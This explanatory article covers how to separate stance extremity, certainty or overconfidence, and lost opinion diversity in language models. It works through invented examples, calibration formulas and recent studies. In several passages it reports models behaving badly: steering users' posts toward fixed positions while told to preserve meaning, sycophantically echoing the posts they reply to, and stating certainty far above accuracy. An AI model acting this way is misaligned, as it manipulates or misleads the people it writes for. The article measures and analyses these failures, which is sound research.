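# Telling apart extreme positions, overconfidence and lost opinion diversity in language models

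## Three different claims behind "language models amplify extremes"

People ask large language models political and moral questions, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for respondents in opinion surveys. Critics often say that these models amplify extremes. They may mean that the models take positions further from the middle than some group of people does, that they sound surer than they should, or that they give a single answer where reasonable people disagree. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often little or no evidence for the other two.

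Suppose a researcher asks a model a hundred times, in separate conversations, whether it agrees that "The city should charge drivers a fee to enter the centre". A model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answers vary. Sixty agree and forty disagree, and nearly all contain a "probably". The developer then updates the model and the researcher asks again. In one possible result, sixty answers still agree but now do so strongly, and nothing else has changed. In a second, the answers split sixty to forty at the same strength as before, but every "probably" has gone. In a third, all hundred answers agree, as mildly and tentatively as before. A newspaper could report any of these changes as the chatbot becoming more extreme, but the researcher would need a different measure to detect each one.

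### Position, certainty and diversity

A stance is the position an answer takes on a proposition. A five-point scale is enough to score it: -2 for strongly against, -1 for against, 0 for neutral or balanced, +1 for in favour and +2 for strongly in favour. Stance extremity is the average distance of answers from neutral, whichever side they take. For *n* answers with stances s₁ to sₙ, it is (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)/n. Average lean is the mean of the signed scores, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. It shows which side the answers favour overall, but it is a poor measure of extremity because strong answers on opposite sides cancel out.

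The hundred original answers have an extremity of 1.0 and a lean of +0.2. When the sixty favourable answers move to +2, extremity rises to 1.6 and lean to +0.8. When all the answers converge on mild agreement, extremity stays at 1.0 but lean rises to +1.0. Someone who measured only lean would therefore wrongly conclude that the convergence was the more extreme update.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found this difference in real models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, they gave eight freely downloadable models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answer options each, using hundreds of variations of the prompt. They counted how often a model's most probable answer was one of the two outer options ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"). Separately, they counted how often it pointed in an expected direction, which was the libertarian left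 for a model with no assigned role. When the prompt asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of outer answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose outer options on 79% of the economic items, but its answers matched the expected direction no more often than chance, so its average position was near the centre of the compass. Debevc and colleagues attribute that position to a weak response to the content of the propositions and warn against calling it centrism.

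Certainty is how much confidence an answer expresses. Researchers can measure it from a stated number ("I am 80% sure"), from wording ("probably", "without question") or from the probability the model assigns to the answer. An answer can take a strong stance with low certainty: "The fee should be high and start tomorrow, though I could easily be wrong about that."

Overconfidence is a narrower claim. A model is overconfident when its certainty exceeds the rate at which its answers are correct. If it gives a hundred answers with 90% certainty and seventy are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This definition needs a standard of correctness. There is one for a prediction such as "A fee will cut traffic in the centre by a tenth within a year", but none that all sides accept for "The city should charge drivers a fee". So the update that removed every "probably" made the model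 more certain, but the policy question alone doesn't show that the model is overconfident. A critic may still find that tone unsuitable for a contested question, but this is a judgement about how a model should talk, and an accuracy score cannot settle it.

Opinion diversity is the range of stances that language models express on a question. It can refer to variation across a model's repeated answers, among the views set out in a single answer, across answers to prompts that assign the model different viewpoints (such as a shopkeeper's or a commuter's), or between different models. Anyone who claims that diversity has been lost needs to specify which of these they mean.

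Stance entropy measures the spread of stances across repeated answers. If pₖ is the share of answers with stance *k*, the entropy is -Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ bits. It is zero when every answer takes the same stance and about 2.32 when all five stances are equally common. The sixty-forty split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and this doesn't change when the sixty answers shift to a more extreme stance, because entropy depends only on the shares and not on how far apart the stances are.

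### Four invented models

Four invented models, each answering the fee question a hundred times, show that these properties can occur in different combinations. Certainty here means the number given for it in each answer.

| Invented model | Stances of its 100 answers | Stated certainty | Stance extremity | Average lean | Stance entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme but varied | 50 at +2, 50 at -2 | 70% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
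| Moderate but uniform | 100 at +1 | 70% | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Hedged but uniform | 100 at +2 | 55% | 2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Certain but varied | 25 at -1, 50 at 0, 25 at +1 | 95% | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A study of average positions would classify the extreme but varied model as centrist. No single answer from the moderate but uniform model would seem radical to a user, but they would never see an objection to the fee, however often they asked. The hedged but uniform model is perhaps the easiest to misjudge, because it takes the strongest available stance every time in a modest tone. If the proposition were factual, the certain but varied model's answers would be overconfident, and we could tell this without knowing the truth, because no stance accounts for more than half of its answers. At most half can therefore be right, yet the model states 95% certainty.

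Extremity, certainty and diversity are not fully independent. An extremity of 0 means every answer is neutral, so entropy is also 0, and an extremity of 2 leaves only two possible stances, so entropy is at most one bit. Certainty has no such mathematical constraint when researchers measure it from the numbers or wording in the model's answers. But if they measure it from the model's own probabilities, it is tied to diversity, because a model that gives "agree" a probability of 98% will answer "agree" almost every time.

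Simulated opinions can also become less diverse while their political structure, meaning the pattern of which proposals divide left from right, becomes more like that of real people. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) compared the choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults made between policy proposals with the choices language models made in each person's place. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated participants' positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of that of the real participants' positions. The prompts gave each participant's place on a numbered left-right scale. When the researchers labelled the ends of that scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" for one of the models, the simulated left-right divide in Chile changed from opposing the human one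 (a correlation of -0.44) to resembling it (0.41), but the variance among the simulated Chileans shrank further.

### The precedent in social psychology

Social psychologists faced a similar confusion when studying attitude strength in people, meaning what makes some attitudes stable and consequential while others fade. Krosnick and colleagues (1993), in *Attitude Strength*, listed extremity and certainty among the attributes of strong attitudes, along with importance, knowledge, intensity and several others. They objected that researchers often treated some of these attributes as interchangeable, or as symptoms of one underlying trait. In three studies, they measured each attribute by more than one method, so that a link between two attributes would not merely reflect how the questions were asked. Some attributes were strongly related, but most were not, and they concluded that it made most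 sense to treat them all as distinct.

The precedent applies only partly to models. People with extreme attitudes tend to be more certain of them, which may be why readers assume that a chatbot that sounds sure holds an extreme position. A model trained on human writing may or may not reproduce that link, so researchers have to measure it. The psychologists' list also does not include opinion diversity. A person rarely answers the same question a hundred times with no memory of the earlier answers, so researchers measure the spread of human opinion across a population. They can treat a model as either one respondent or a crowd, and that choice affects how much disagreement counts as normal.

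### The choice of reference distribution

"More extreme" and "less diverse" mean nothing without a reference distribution to compare against. The reference may be a surveyed population, the same model at an earlier stage of training, or the stance a user supplied. In *Stance Drift*, for example, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) report that models intensify moderate positions, using the stance assigned in the prompt as the reference.

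The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model's answers on the entry fee have an extremity of 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the city's residents in a survey and 0.9 for an earlier version of the model. The model is then less extreme than the residents but more extreme than the earlier version.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that the variance of language models' simulated survey answers was between 0.67 and 0.85 of the human variance, so the models narrowed opinion compared with people. A random forest, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.72 on the same task, which makes the language models about as good as the conventional method or slightly better. The paper's explanation is that any method that predicts individual answers from scant information drifts towards the population average. If so, part of the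 narrowing comes from the task rather than from a defect specific to language models. The simulated answers are still too uniform for someone who wants a realistic picture of the public.

A finding that models give uniform answers is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work on how similar models' answers to open-ended prompts are. In that work, the most vivid evidence was that two models returned identical text. But people asked to complete "as busy as a …" will often give the same answer too, and without a record of how often they do, nobody can tell whether models do so more often. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues more generally that diversity has meaning only relative to a specified context. For example, a set of texts can have a rich vocabulary and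 still convey only one idea.

Even with a suitable reference, whether uniformity is a fault depends on the model's purpose. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), uniformity does no harm on questions where people are nearly unanimous. The paper also discusses a question on whether a man can justifiably beat his wife, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The most common answer worldwide is 1, but the mean in Kenya is 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o did not vary at all. That is a failure if the model is meant to simulate Kenyan opinion, but many people would want the same uniformity from an assistant that gives advice.

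Whether a model exaggerates polarisation can also depend on the prompt, even when the reference is fixed. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) compares simulated Americans with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, on how differently partisans feel about the two parties. When the prompt gave the model a full description of the person to imitate, the gap was larger than in the survey. Removing the marker of partisan hostility from the description brought the gap to the surveyed value, and removing further details pushed it below.

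Polarisation in this sense is a gap between groups, and it can coexist with a loss of diversity within them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated American publics are more polarised than real ones and less varied within each party. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people and 60 to 69% among simulated ones.

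A jump of that size can look like two parties moving to the extremes even when neither party's average has moved. If two equally large parties have average scores one point apart on an attitude index, the gap between them contributes a variance of 0.25. If opinion within each party has a variance of 2.25, party explains 0.25 out of 2.5, or 10% of the total variance. If the variance within each party shrinks to 0.14 and both averages stay the same, party explains 64%. The percentage alone cannot show whether the parties moved apart or opinion within them became more uniform.

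All of these measures describe what a model writes, not how it affects readers. A one-sided text may persuade people or put them off. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times article of March 2026, Burn-Murdoch describes his finding as an effect on people, writing that chatbots nudge them away from the most extreme positions. Testing a claim like this requires measurements of people, because scores for stance, certainty and diversity can neither confirm nor refute it.

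### Training terms

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. It continues a text in whatever manner the opening suggests, so it can produce a tabloid column from one prompt and a government notice from the next.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which post-trained models showed less diversity than their base models, so a researcher who compares a post-trained model with its base model may well reach a different conclusion from one who compares it with the public. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The model tends to pick up whatever the example answers have in common,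 including how often they hedge.

In preference training, the assistant produces two or more answers to the same prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. Developers often first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how much people would prefer it. They then use these scores to train the assistant. This takes far less human work than asking people about every answer, but the assistant also learns any systematic errors in the reward model's scores.

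An assistant that pursues the score without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, which charges the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the starting model. With the weight placed on the reward, training then maximises

β × (average reward) - KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

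The factor β is the optimisation pressure, so a larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. Research papers more often attach β to the penalty, as (average reward) - β × KL, where a larger β means less pressure. The two forms favour the same trained model when one β is the inverse of the other, so a reader has to convert before comparing figures. If an answer has probability *q* under the starting model and *p* under the trained one, the KL term is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers. For a model that starts by favouring the entry fee in 60% of its answers and opposing it in the rest, the KL term is 0.09 after a shift to 80% and 0.51 after a shift to 100%. The term is larger for unanimity than for a mild shift, but it is still finite, so enough pressure can make the minority answer almost disappear.

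## Measuring how extreme a stated position is

Much of the published evidence on whether chatbots are "extreme" or "middle-of-the-road" is based on their average lean, but strong answers on opposite sides can cancel out in an average. To measure extremity, a researcher has to score how extreme each answer is before averaging.

### A scoring procedure

The first task is to find propositions that some reasonable people defend and others oppose. Debate topics and election questionnaires are convenient sources, but they need checking. The debate topics in *Stance Drift* include "We should protect Antarctica", which has few opponents. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) lists 107 Swedish election issues, including the question "How does AI affect society?", which nobody can support or oppose. Testing each proposition alongside its negation also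 helps. If a model agrees both that the city should charge drivers a fee and that it should not, its answers show a habit of agreeing rather than a position on the fee.

The answer format should allow both a neutral answer and one that makes the case for both sides. The Political Compass Test has four options, none of them neutral, so if "agree" counts as 1 and "strongly agree" as 2, even a model that always picks the mildest options has an extremity of 1. Neutral and two-sided answers both score 0, but they are worth counting separately because an answer that avoids the question is less useful than one that sets out the arguments. Refusals should also be counted separately because they have no position.

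A person or a model then scores each answer from -2 to +2 without knowing which stance the prompt asked for. If a model does the scoring, people should score a sample of the same answers to check the model's scores.

Three numbers summarise the result: stance extremity, average lean and the share of answers at -2 or +2. The share distinguishes sets of answers that have the same extremity. For example, a hundred answers have an extremity of 1.0 if all of them are mild (-1 or +1), or if fifty are neutral and fifty are at -2 or +2.

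### Models that voice an assigned stance

Liu and colleagues tested whether a position stays the same when one call to a model writes an argument for it and another call reads the argument. For each combination of 112 debate propositions and five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", they told a model to write an argument of at most 100 words that fitted the stance without naming it. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, received the proposition and the argument and picked one of the five stances. They ran 100 trials per combination on each of nine models.

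The results for each model form a five-by-five table, with a row for each assigned stance and a column for each stance read back. The average of the diagonal is the preservation rate, which is 1 if every stance is read back unchanged and 0.2 if the reader guesses at random. Entries off the diagonal show drift. Liu and colleagues use "polarisation" for a shift from "agree" to "agree strongly", or from "disagree" to "disagree strongly". "Intensification" is clearer, because "polarisation" also means a gap between groups. The opposite change, from a strong stance to a mild one on the same side, is moderation.

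With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, "agree strongly" stayed unchanged 99.6% of the time and "disagree strongly" 98.2%, but "agree" stayed unchanged only 14.7% of the time and "disagree" 13.6%. Intensification made up 32.8% of all transitions and moderation 0.2%. Only two of the five starting stances can intensify, so the highest possible share is 40%, and 32.8% means that 82% of the mild stances became strong ones.

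The five assigned stances, in equal proportions, have an extremity of 1.2, with 40% at the ends of the scale and an average lean of 0. After one round of writing and reading, the published shares imply an extremity of about 1.6 and at least 72% at the ends, while the average lean stays within 0.2 of zero. Tracking only the average lean would miss nearly all of this change.

The other eight models intensified less than GPT-5.4, though most of them made other errors more often. The table gives each outcome as a share of all transitions.

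| Model | Preserved | Intensified | Moderated | Switched sides | Left neutral | Became neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
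| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.041 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.087 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.000 |

Every model intensified positions more than it moderated them. Gemma 3n and GPT-3.5 Turbo more often got the side wrong. GPT-5.4 rarely did, so it would look faithful in a test that recorded only "for" and "against". Some models also treated the two sides differently. For example, GPT-4.1 preserved "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" only 17%.

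Most of the remedies Liu and colleagues tried had little effect. With GPT-4o mini, reordering the options, adding worked examples and instructing the model to check its output against the stance each changed the preservation rate by no more than about 0.02. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 0.593 to 0.637 when it was prompted to check its work as an impartial reviewer would. It reached 0.775 when they also raised the model's reasoning effort, a setting that lets it work through a task at greater length before answering. Even then, intensification made up 0.119 of all transitions, about six times the share of moderation. The extra reasoning also lowered the survival rate of "neutral" from 72% to 61%.

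### Whether the drift comes from writing or reading

Either of the two model calls can introduce an error, and the preservation rate does not show which one did. Liu and colleagues therefore asked nine people to read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each assigned stance. They treated the majority label as each argument's true stance.

When the assigned stance was "disagree", the annotators' majority label was "disagree" for all twenty arguments, but GPT-5.4 labeled every one "disagree strongly". The arguments were as mild as the prompt required, and GPT-5.4 overstated their stance, perhaps because it mistook confident wording for a strong stance.

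When the assigned stance was "agree", the writing failed. People read all twenty arguments as opposing the abandonment of AI, and one opens, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." When the stance was "neutral", both the writing and the labeling had errors. Five of the twenty arguments took a side, and GPT-5.4's label differed from the human label for thirteen of the twenty.

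This check weakens the natural interpretation of the main result, that models write more extreme arguments than users ask for. Liu and colleagues point out that a reader that found moderate and strong positions equally hard to identify would understate positions as often as it overstated them. But a reader that tended to choose "strongly" would produce the pattern they found, and GPT-5.4 seems to have done so on this proposition. The 100-word limit may also contribute, because it leaves little room for the qualifications that separate "agree" from "agree strongly".

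This single proposition cannot settle the question, and it was unusual. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 switched sides on "agree" only 7.6% of the time. A reading error also does harm when the recipient of a message relies on a model to summarise it. Still, claiming that the texts themselves are more extreme would require human readers for many more propositions.

### Models that choose their own position

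Chalmers University of Technology's October press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), seems to report the opposite result. It describes the study in which Bruinsma and colleagues gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a social media caption, on each of the 107 Swedish issues. Each task came in three versions, which named the proposal without comment, called it a good idea or called it a bad idea. The models returned usable text for 98.7% of the 148,302 prompts. Only the first version reveals a default position, so the findings about defaults come from about 49,000 texts.

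Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five stance categories, which Bruinsma and colleagues converted to a scale from -2 to +2. Their scale has the same range as the one used here, but its scores mean something different. A text scores +2 if it gives only arguments in favour and +1 if it overwhelmingly favours the proposal but includes at least one caveat. A mildly worded text with no counterargument therefore scores higher than a strongly worded one that mentions a single drawback, so the scale measures one-sidedness more than strength. The team had prepared 540 texts for human coders to check the sorting but had not finished that check.

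They then averaged the signed scores of each model on each issue. As they acknowledge, an average near zero can mean that most texts were neutral or that supportive and opposing texts cancelled out. For example, xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote 74 scored texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender: 11 only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. It also refused three times. The average of -0.46 suggests mild opposition, but only 17 of the texts were mildly opposed. The same counts give an extremity of 1.08, with 42% of the texts at the ends of the scale.

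For the other models, the best available evidence is the number of issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category.

| Model | Issues with mostly neutral or balanced texts | Issues with mostly one-sided support | Issues with no majority category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 54 |
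| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 |

GPT also had five issues on which most texts supported the proposal with some caveat. No model had a majority of opposing texts on any issue.

Models can be near the political middle for different reasons. GPT is there because it mostly writes neutral or balanced text. DeepSeek and Mistral wrote one-sided support more often than neutral text, but they can still end up near the middle because the proposals include both left-wing and right-wing demands, such as "The rich should pay more tax" and "Lower taxes". A model that argues for every proposal will back the left on some issues and the right on others. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive demand, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one.

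The prompts may have encouraged this. As an example of a neutral prompt, Bruinsma and colleagues give a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already takes a side. They caution that the absence of opposing majorities may reflect the wording and choice of proposals as well as the models.

Their comparison with political parties also cannot show that the models are moderate. The party positions come from questionnaires without a neutral option, so every party sits at -2, -1, +1 or +2 on every issue. A model that wrote only neutral text would be between 1 and 2 points from each party on average. The actual distances range from 1.45 to 1.92, which fits neutral texts and one-sided texts that match a party on some issues and contradict it on others equally well. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but no difference between parties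 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. That supports the university's statement that the models favour no single party, which is a weaker claim than its headline.

### How both results can hold

*Stance Drift* concerns how a model voices a view it has been assigned, while the Swedish study concerns what a model writes when it hasn't been assigned one, so neither study's result predicts the other's. For example, a model could answer a neutral request about the entry fee with a balanced memo and still turn a resident's lukewarm support into a passionate letter to the council.

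The Swedish prompts that named a side are closer to the design of *Stance Drift*. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, 83% to 93% of the texts supported it, depending on the model, and when it called the proposal a bad idea, 97% to 99% opposed it. The models usually took the requested side, but these results don't show whether they argued for it more strongly than asked, because the prompts didn't specify how strongly to argue and the percentages combine one-sided texts with qualified ones.

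OpenAI's political-bias evaluation, published in October 2025 as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, has five categories. It scores user escalation, where an answer mirrors and amplifies the political slant of a prompt, separately from personal political expression, where the model presents political opinions as its own. The escalation score doesn't measure position alone, because charged language can count as escalation even when the answer backs the same policy as the user.

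### More partisan wording with less hostility

"Extreme" can also describe the tone of a debate, which can change independently of the positions people take. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) examined 6.88 million posts and comments by 334,002 users on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal patterns.

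The political slant score is based on a comment's vocabulary. It is closer to -1 if the comment uses phrases that Democrats favoured in the 2021 Congressional Record, such as "gun violence", and closer to +1 if it uses phrases that Republicans favoured, such as "illegal immigrants". After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 towards the liberal end, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 towards the conservative end. Hostility, measured by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 in both groups. Toxicity, the predicted share of people who would find the comment toxic, fell by about 0.002.

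These shifts are tiny on their scales, but most comments have similar scores. Wang and colleagues calculate that the change in slant would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, and the change in toxicity would move a comment from the middle of its group to the least toxic fifth. They present both as changes in what people posted, which may not reflect changes in what people believed.

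A weakness in the design could produce the ideological result even if ChatGPT had no effect. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative from their comments between June and the start of December 2021. This window contains the whole "before" period of the comparison year, September to November 2021. Some authors will have been classified as liberal only because they happened to use liberal phrases in those months, and their later comments would tend to move back towards the centre. The comparison year would then show a false moderation after November, but the ChatGPT year would not, because both its "before" and "after" periods came after the classification. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the ChatGPT year's change would therefore make the ChatGPT year look polarising.

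This distortion should be greatest for authors who comment rarely, since a few comments are a poor guide to someone's politics. Wang and colleagues found an effect about four times as large among less active liberal authors as among active ones, with a similar pattern for conservatives. They attribute it to heavier use of ChatGPT, and note that less active authors also began to write longer and more predictable comments. Both explanations may be partly right. When they moved the supposed release date six months earlier, less active authors appeared to shift in the opposite direction. The distortion would also produce this result if the comparison dates moved with the release date. It is less of a problem for the fall in hostility, because nobody sorted the authors by how hostile they were.

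The paper's evidence that language models caused the shift is also indirect. The paper counts the 30% of comments that scored lowest on a detector of human writing as assisted by a language model. It finds that these replies moved towards the position of the post they answered, and links this pattern to sycophancy. But the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though three of the four periods in the data ended before ChatGPT existed, so it evidently mistakes much human writing for machine text.

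### Edits that push every post the same way

A model can also move a user's position in a fixed direction, whichever side the user started on. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to improve human-written posts on contested topics while keeping the author's voice and meaning. They measured bias as the change in each post's rating by a set of classifiers, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump towards "in favour" and posts on atheism towards "against". The other models mostly showed similar patterns.

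A change in average lean does not show whether positions have become more extreme. Suppose an edit raises a favourable post's rating from 0.7 to 0.8 and an unfavourable one's from 0.3 to 0.4. The average rating rises by 0.1, but the first post is now further from the midpoint of 0.5 and the second is closer to it, so their average distance from the midpoint is still 0.2. The ratings also reflect how confident a classifier is that a post is favourable, so a post can score higher because the edit made it clearer.

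The study's main analysis leaves out edits that made a post switch sides, on the grounds that few users would publish them. In the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) write that the models "consistently changed the direction" of posts, which readers could wrongly take to mean that the posts switched sides.

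Tsirtsis and colleagues also write that social networks amplify these biases, and here too the amplified quantity is the average opinion. In their simplest model, an edit turns an opinion *x* into m·x + (1 - m)·ν, which moves it part of the way towards a fixed point ν. An opinion more favourable than ν becomes less favourable. Each person then combines their original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of the people they follow. If everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of edits multiplied by

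(1 - λ) / (λ + (1 - λ)(1 - m)).

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. In simulations of opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% used Gemma's edits, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. Nobody has yet observed an effect of that size in people.

The direction of such a bias can depend on a single line in a prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to posts, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the author's side an estimated 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. Most of that gap came from a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that guideline, the difference was not statistically significant.

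## Measuring certainty, and when it counts as overconfidence

The three measures of certainty (the answer's probability, a stated number and the wording) can differ for the same answer. When a user asks whether an entry fee will reduce traffic, a model might write "probably yes", say it is 90% certain if asked for a number, and assign the word "yes" a probability of 99%.

### Three readings of one answer

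A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score lower for being long. Both measure how likely the model is to write those particular words, not how likely they are to be true. If a model is equally likely to write "a tenth" and "10%", neither can have a probability above 50%, even if the model always gives that figure.

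The result also depends on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five fairly small, freely downloadable models and four sets of factual questions. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the question alone and 0.732 when it followed the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. With the question alone, the score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. A researcher could therefore have called the same answers underconfident or overconfident. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, perhaps because a chat model given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so it is unlikely to start with just the answer.

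*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning before the answer distorts the probability in another way. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak.

A probability stated by the model is easier to obtain, because anyone can ask for one. But Kim and Kang found that it barely separates right answers from plausible wrong ones. They supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The model rated correct answers 5.6 percentage points higher than wrong answers taken from another model, and in 22% of the pairs it rated the correct answer lower.

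Users normally see a model's certainty expressed in words, which researchers have to convert into numbers before they can compare answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual methods: people assign a value to each phrase, researchers learn a conversion from a small scored sample, or a second model reads the phrase in context. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites evidence that conversions made by a model depend heavily on that model's assumptions.

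Models and people also read the same phrase differently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models put probability words in much the same order as people do but attach distorted numbers to them. For example, chatbots use "likely" to mean 80%, while people take it to mean 65%, according to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), which presents work by Mayank Kejriwal. If a model's "likely" answers are correct 80% of the time, the model is using the word accurately by its own definition, but readers will underestimate how often those answers are correct.

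The evidence on whether wording tracks accuracy is mixed. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether they answered emphatically or with a hedge, so a reader could learn almost nothing about accuracy from their wording. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared all three readings in 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice exam and found that wording matched accuracy best. The prompts asked for both a number and a verbal expression of uncertainty, so the result may show what models can express on request rather than how they usually talk.

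### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% certainty are correct 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. To test this, researchers sort answers into bins by certainty and compare the average certainty in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

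ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ - certaintyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and n is the total. The ECE does not show the direction of the error. The signed gap, average certainty minus accuracy, shows the direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in it.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between certainty and outcome. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states 95%. Its signed gap is 25 percentage points. Each correct answer adds (0.95 - 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. If the model always stated 70%, the score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference, 0.0625, is the square of the 25-point gap.

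The remaining 0.21 comes from the model being equally sure of every answer. A model can do better by being surer where it is more often right. All four invented models in the table are right on 70% of the questions overall.

| Stated certainty | Signed gap (points) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | +25 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest, and correct at those rates | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
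| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest, but correct 70% of the time on both | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The model in the last row is not overconfident on average, but its certainty is off by 20 points on every question. The answers it gives with 90% certainty are wrong as often as those it gives with 50% certainty.

Real models are also overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% certainty and were right 79% of the time. GPT-4o stated 86% certainty on logic problems from a law school admission test but solved only 36% of them. On reading comprehension, it stated 79% certainty and was right 93% of the time. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people, whose certainty also changes less than their accuracy as questions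 get harder. The average gap of nine points between certainty and accuracy therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

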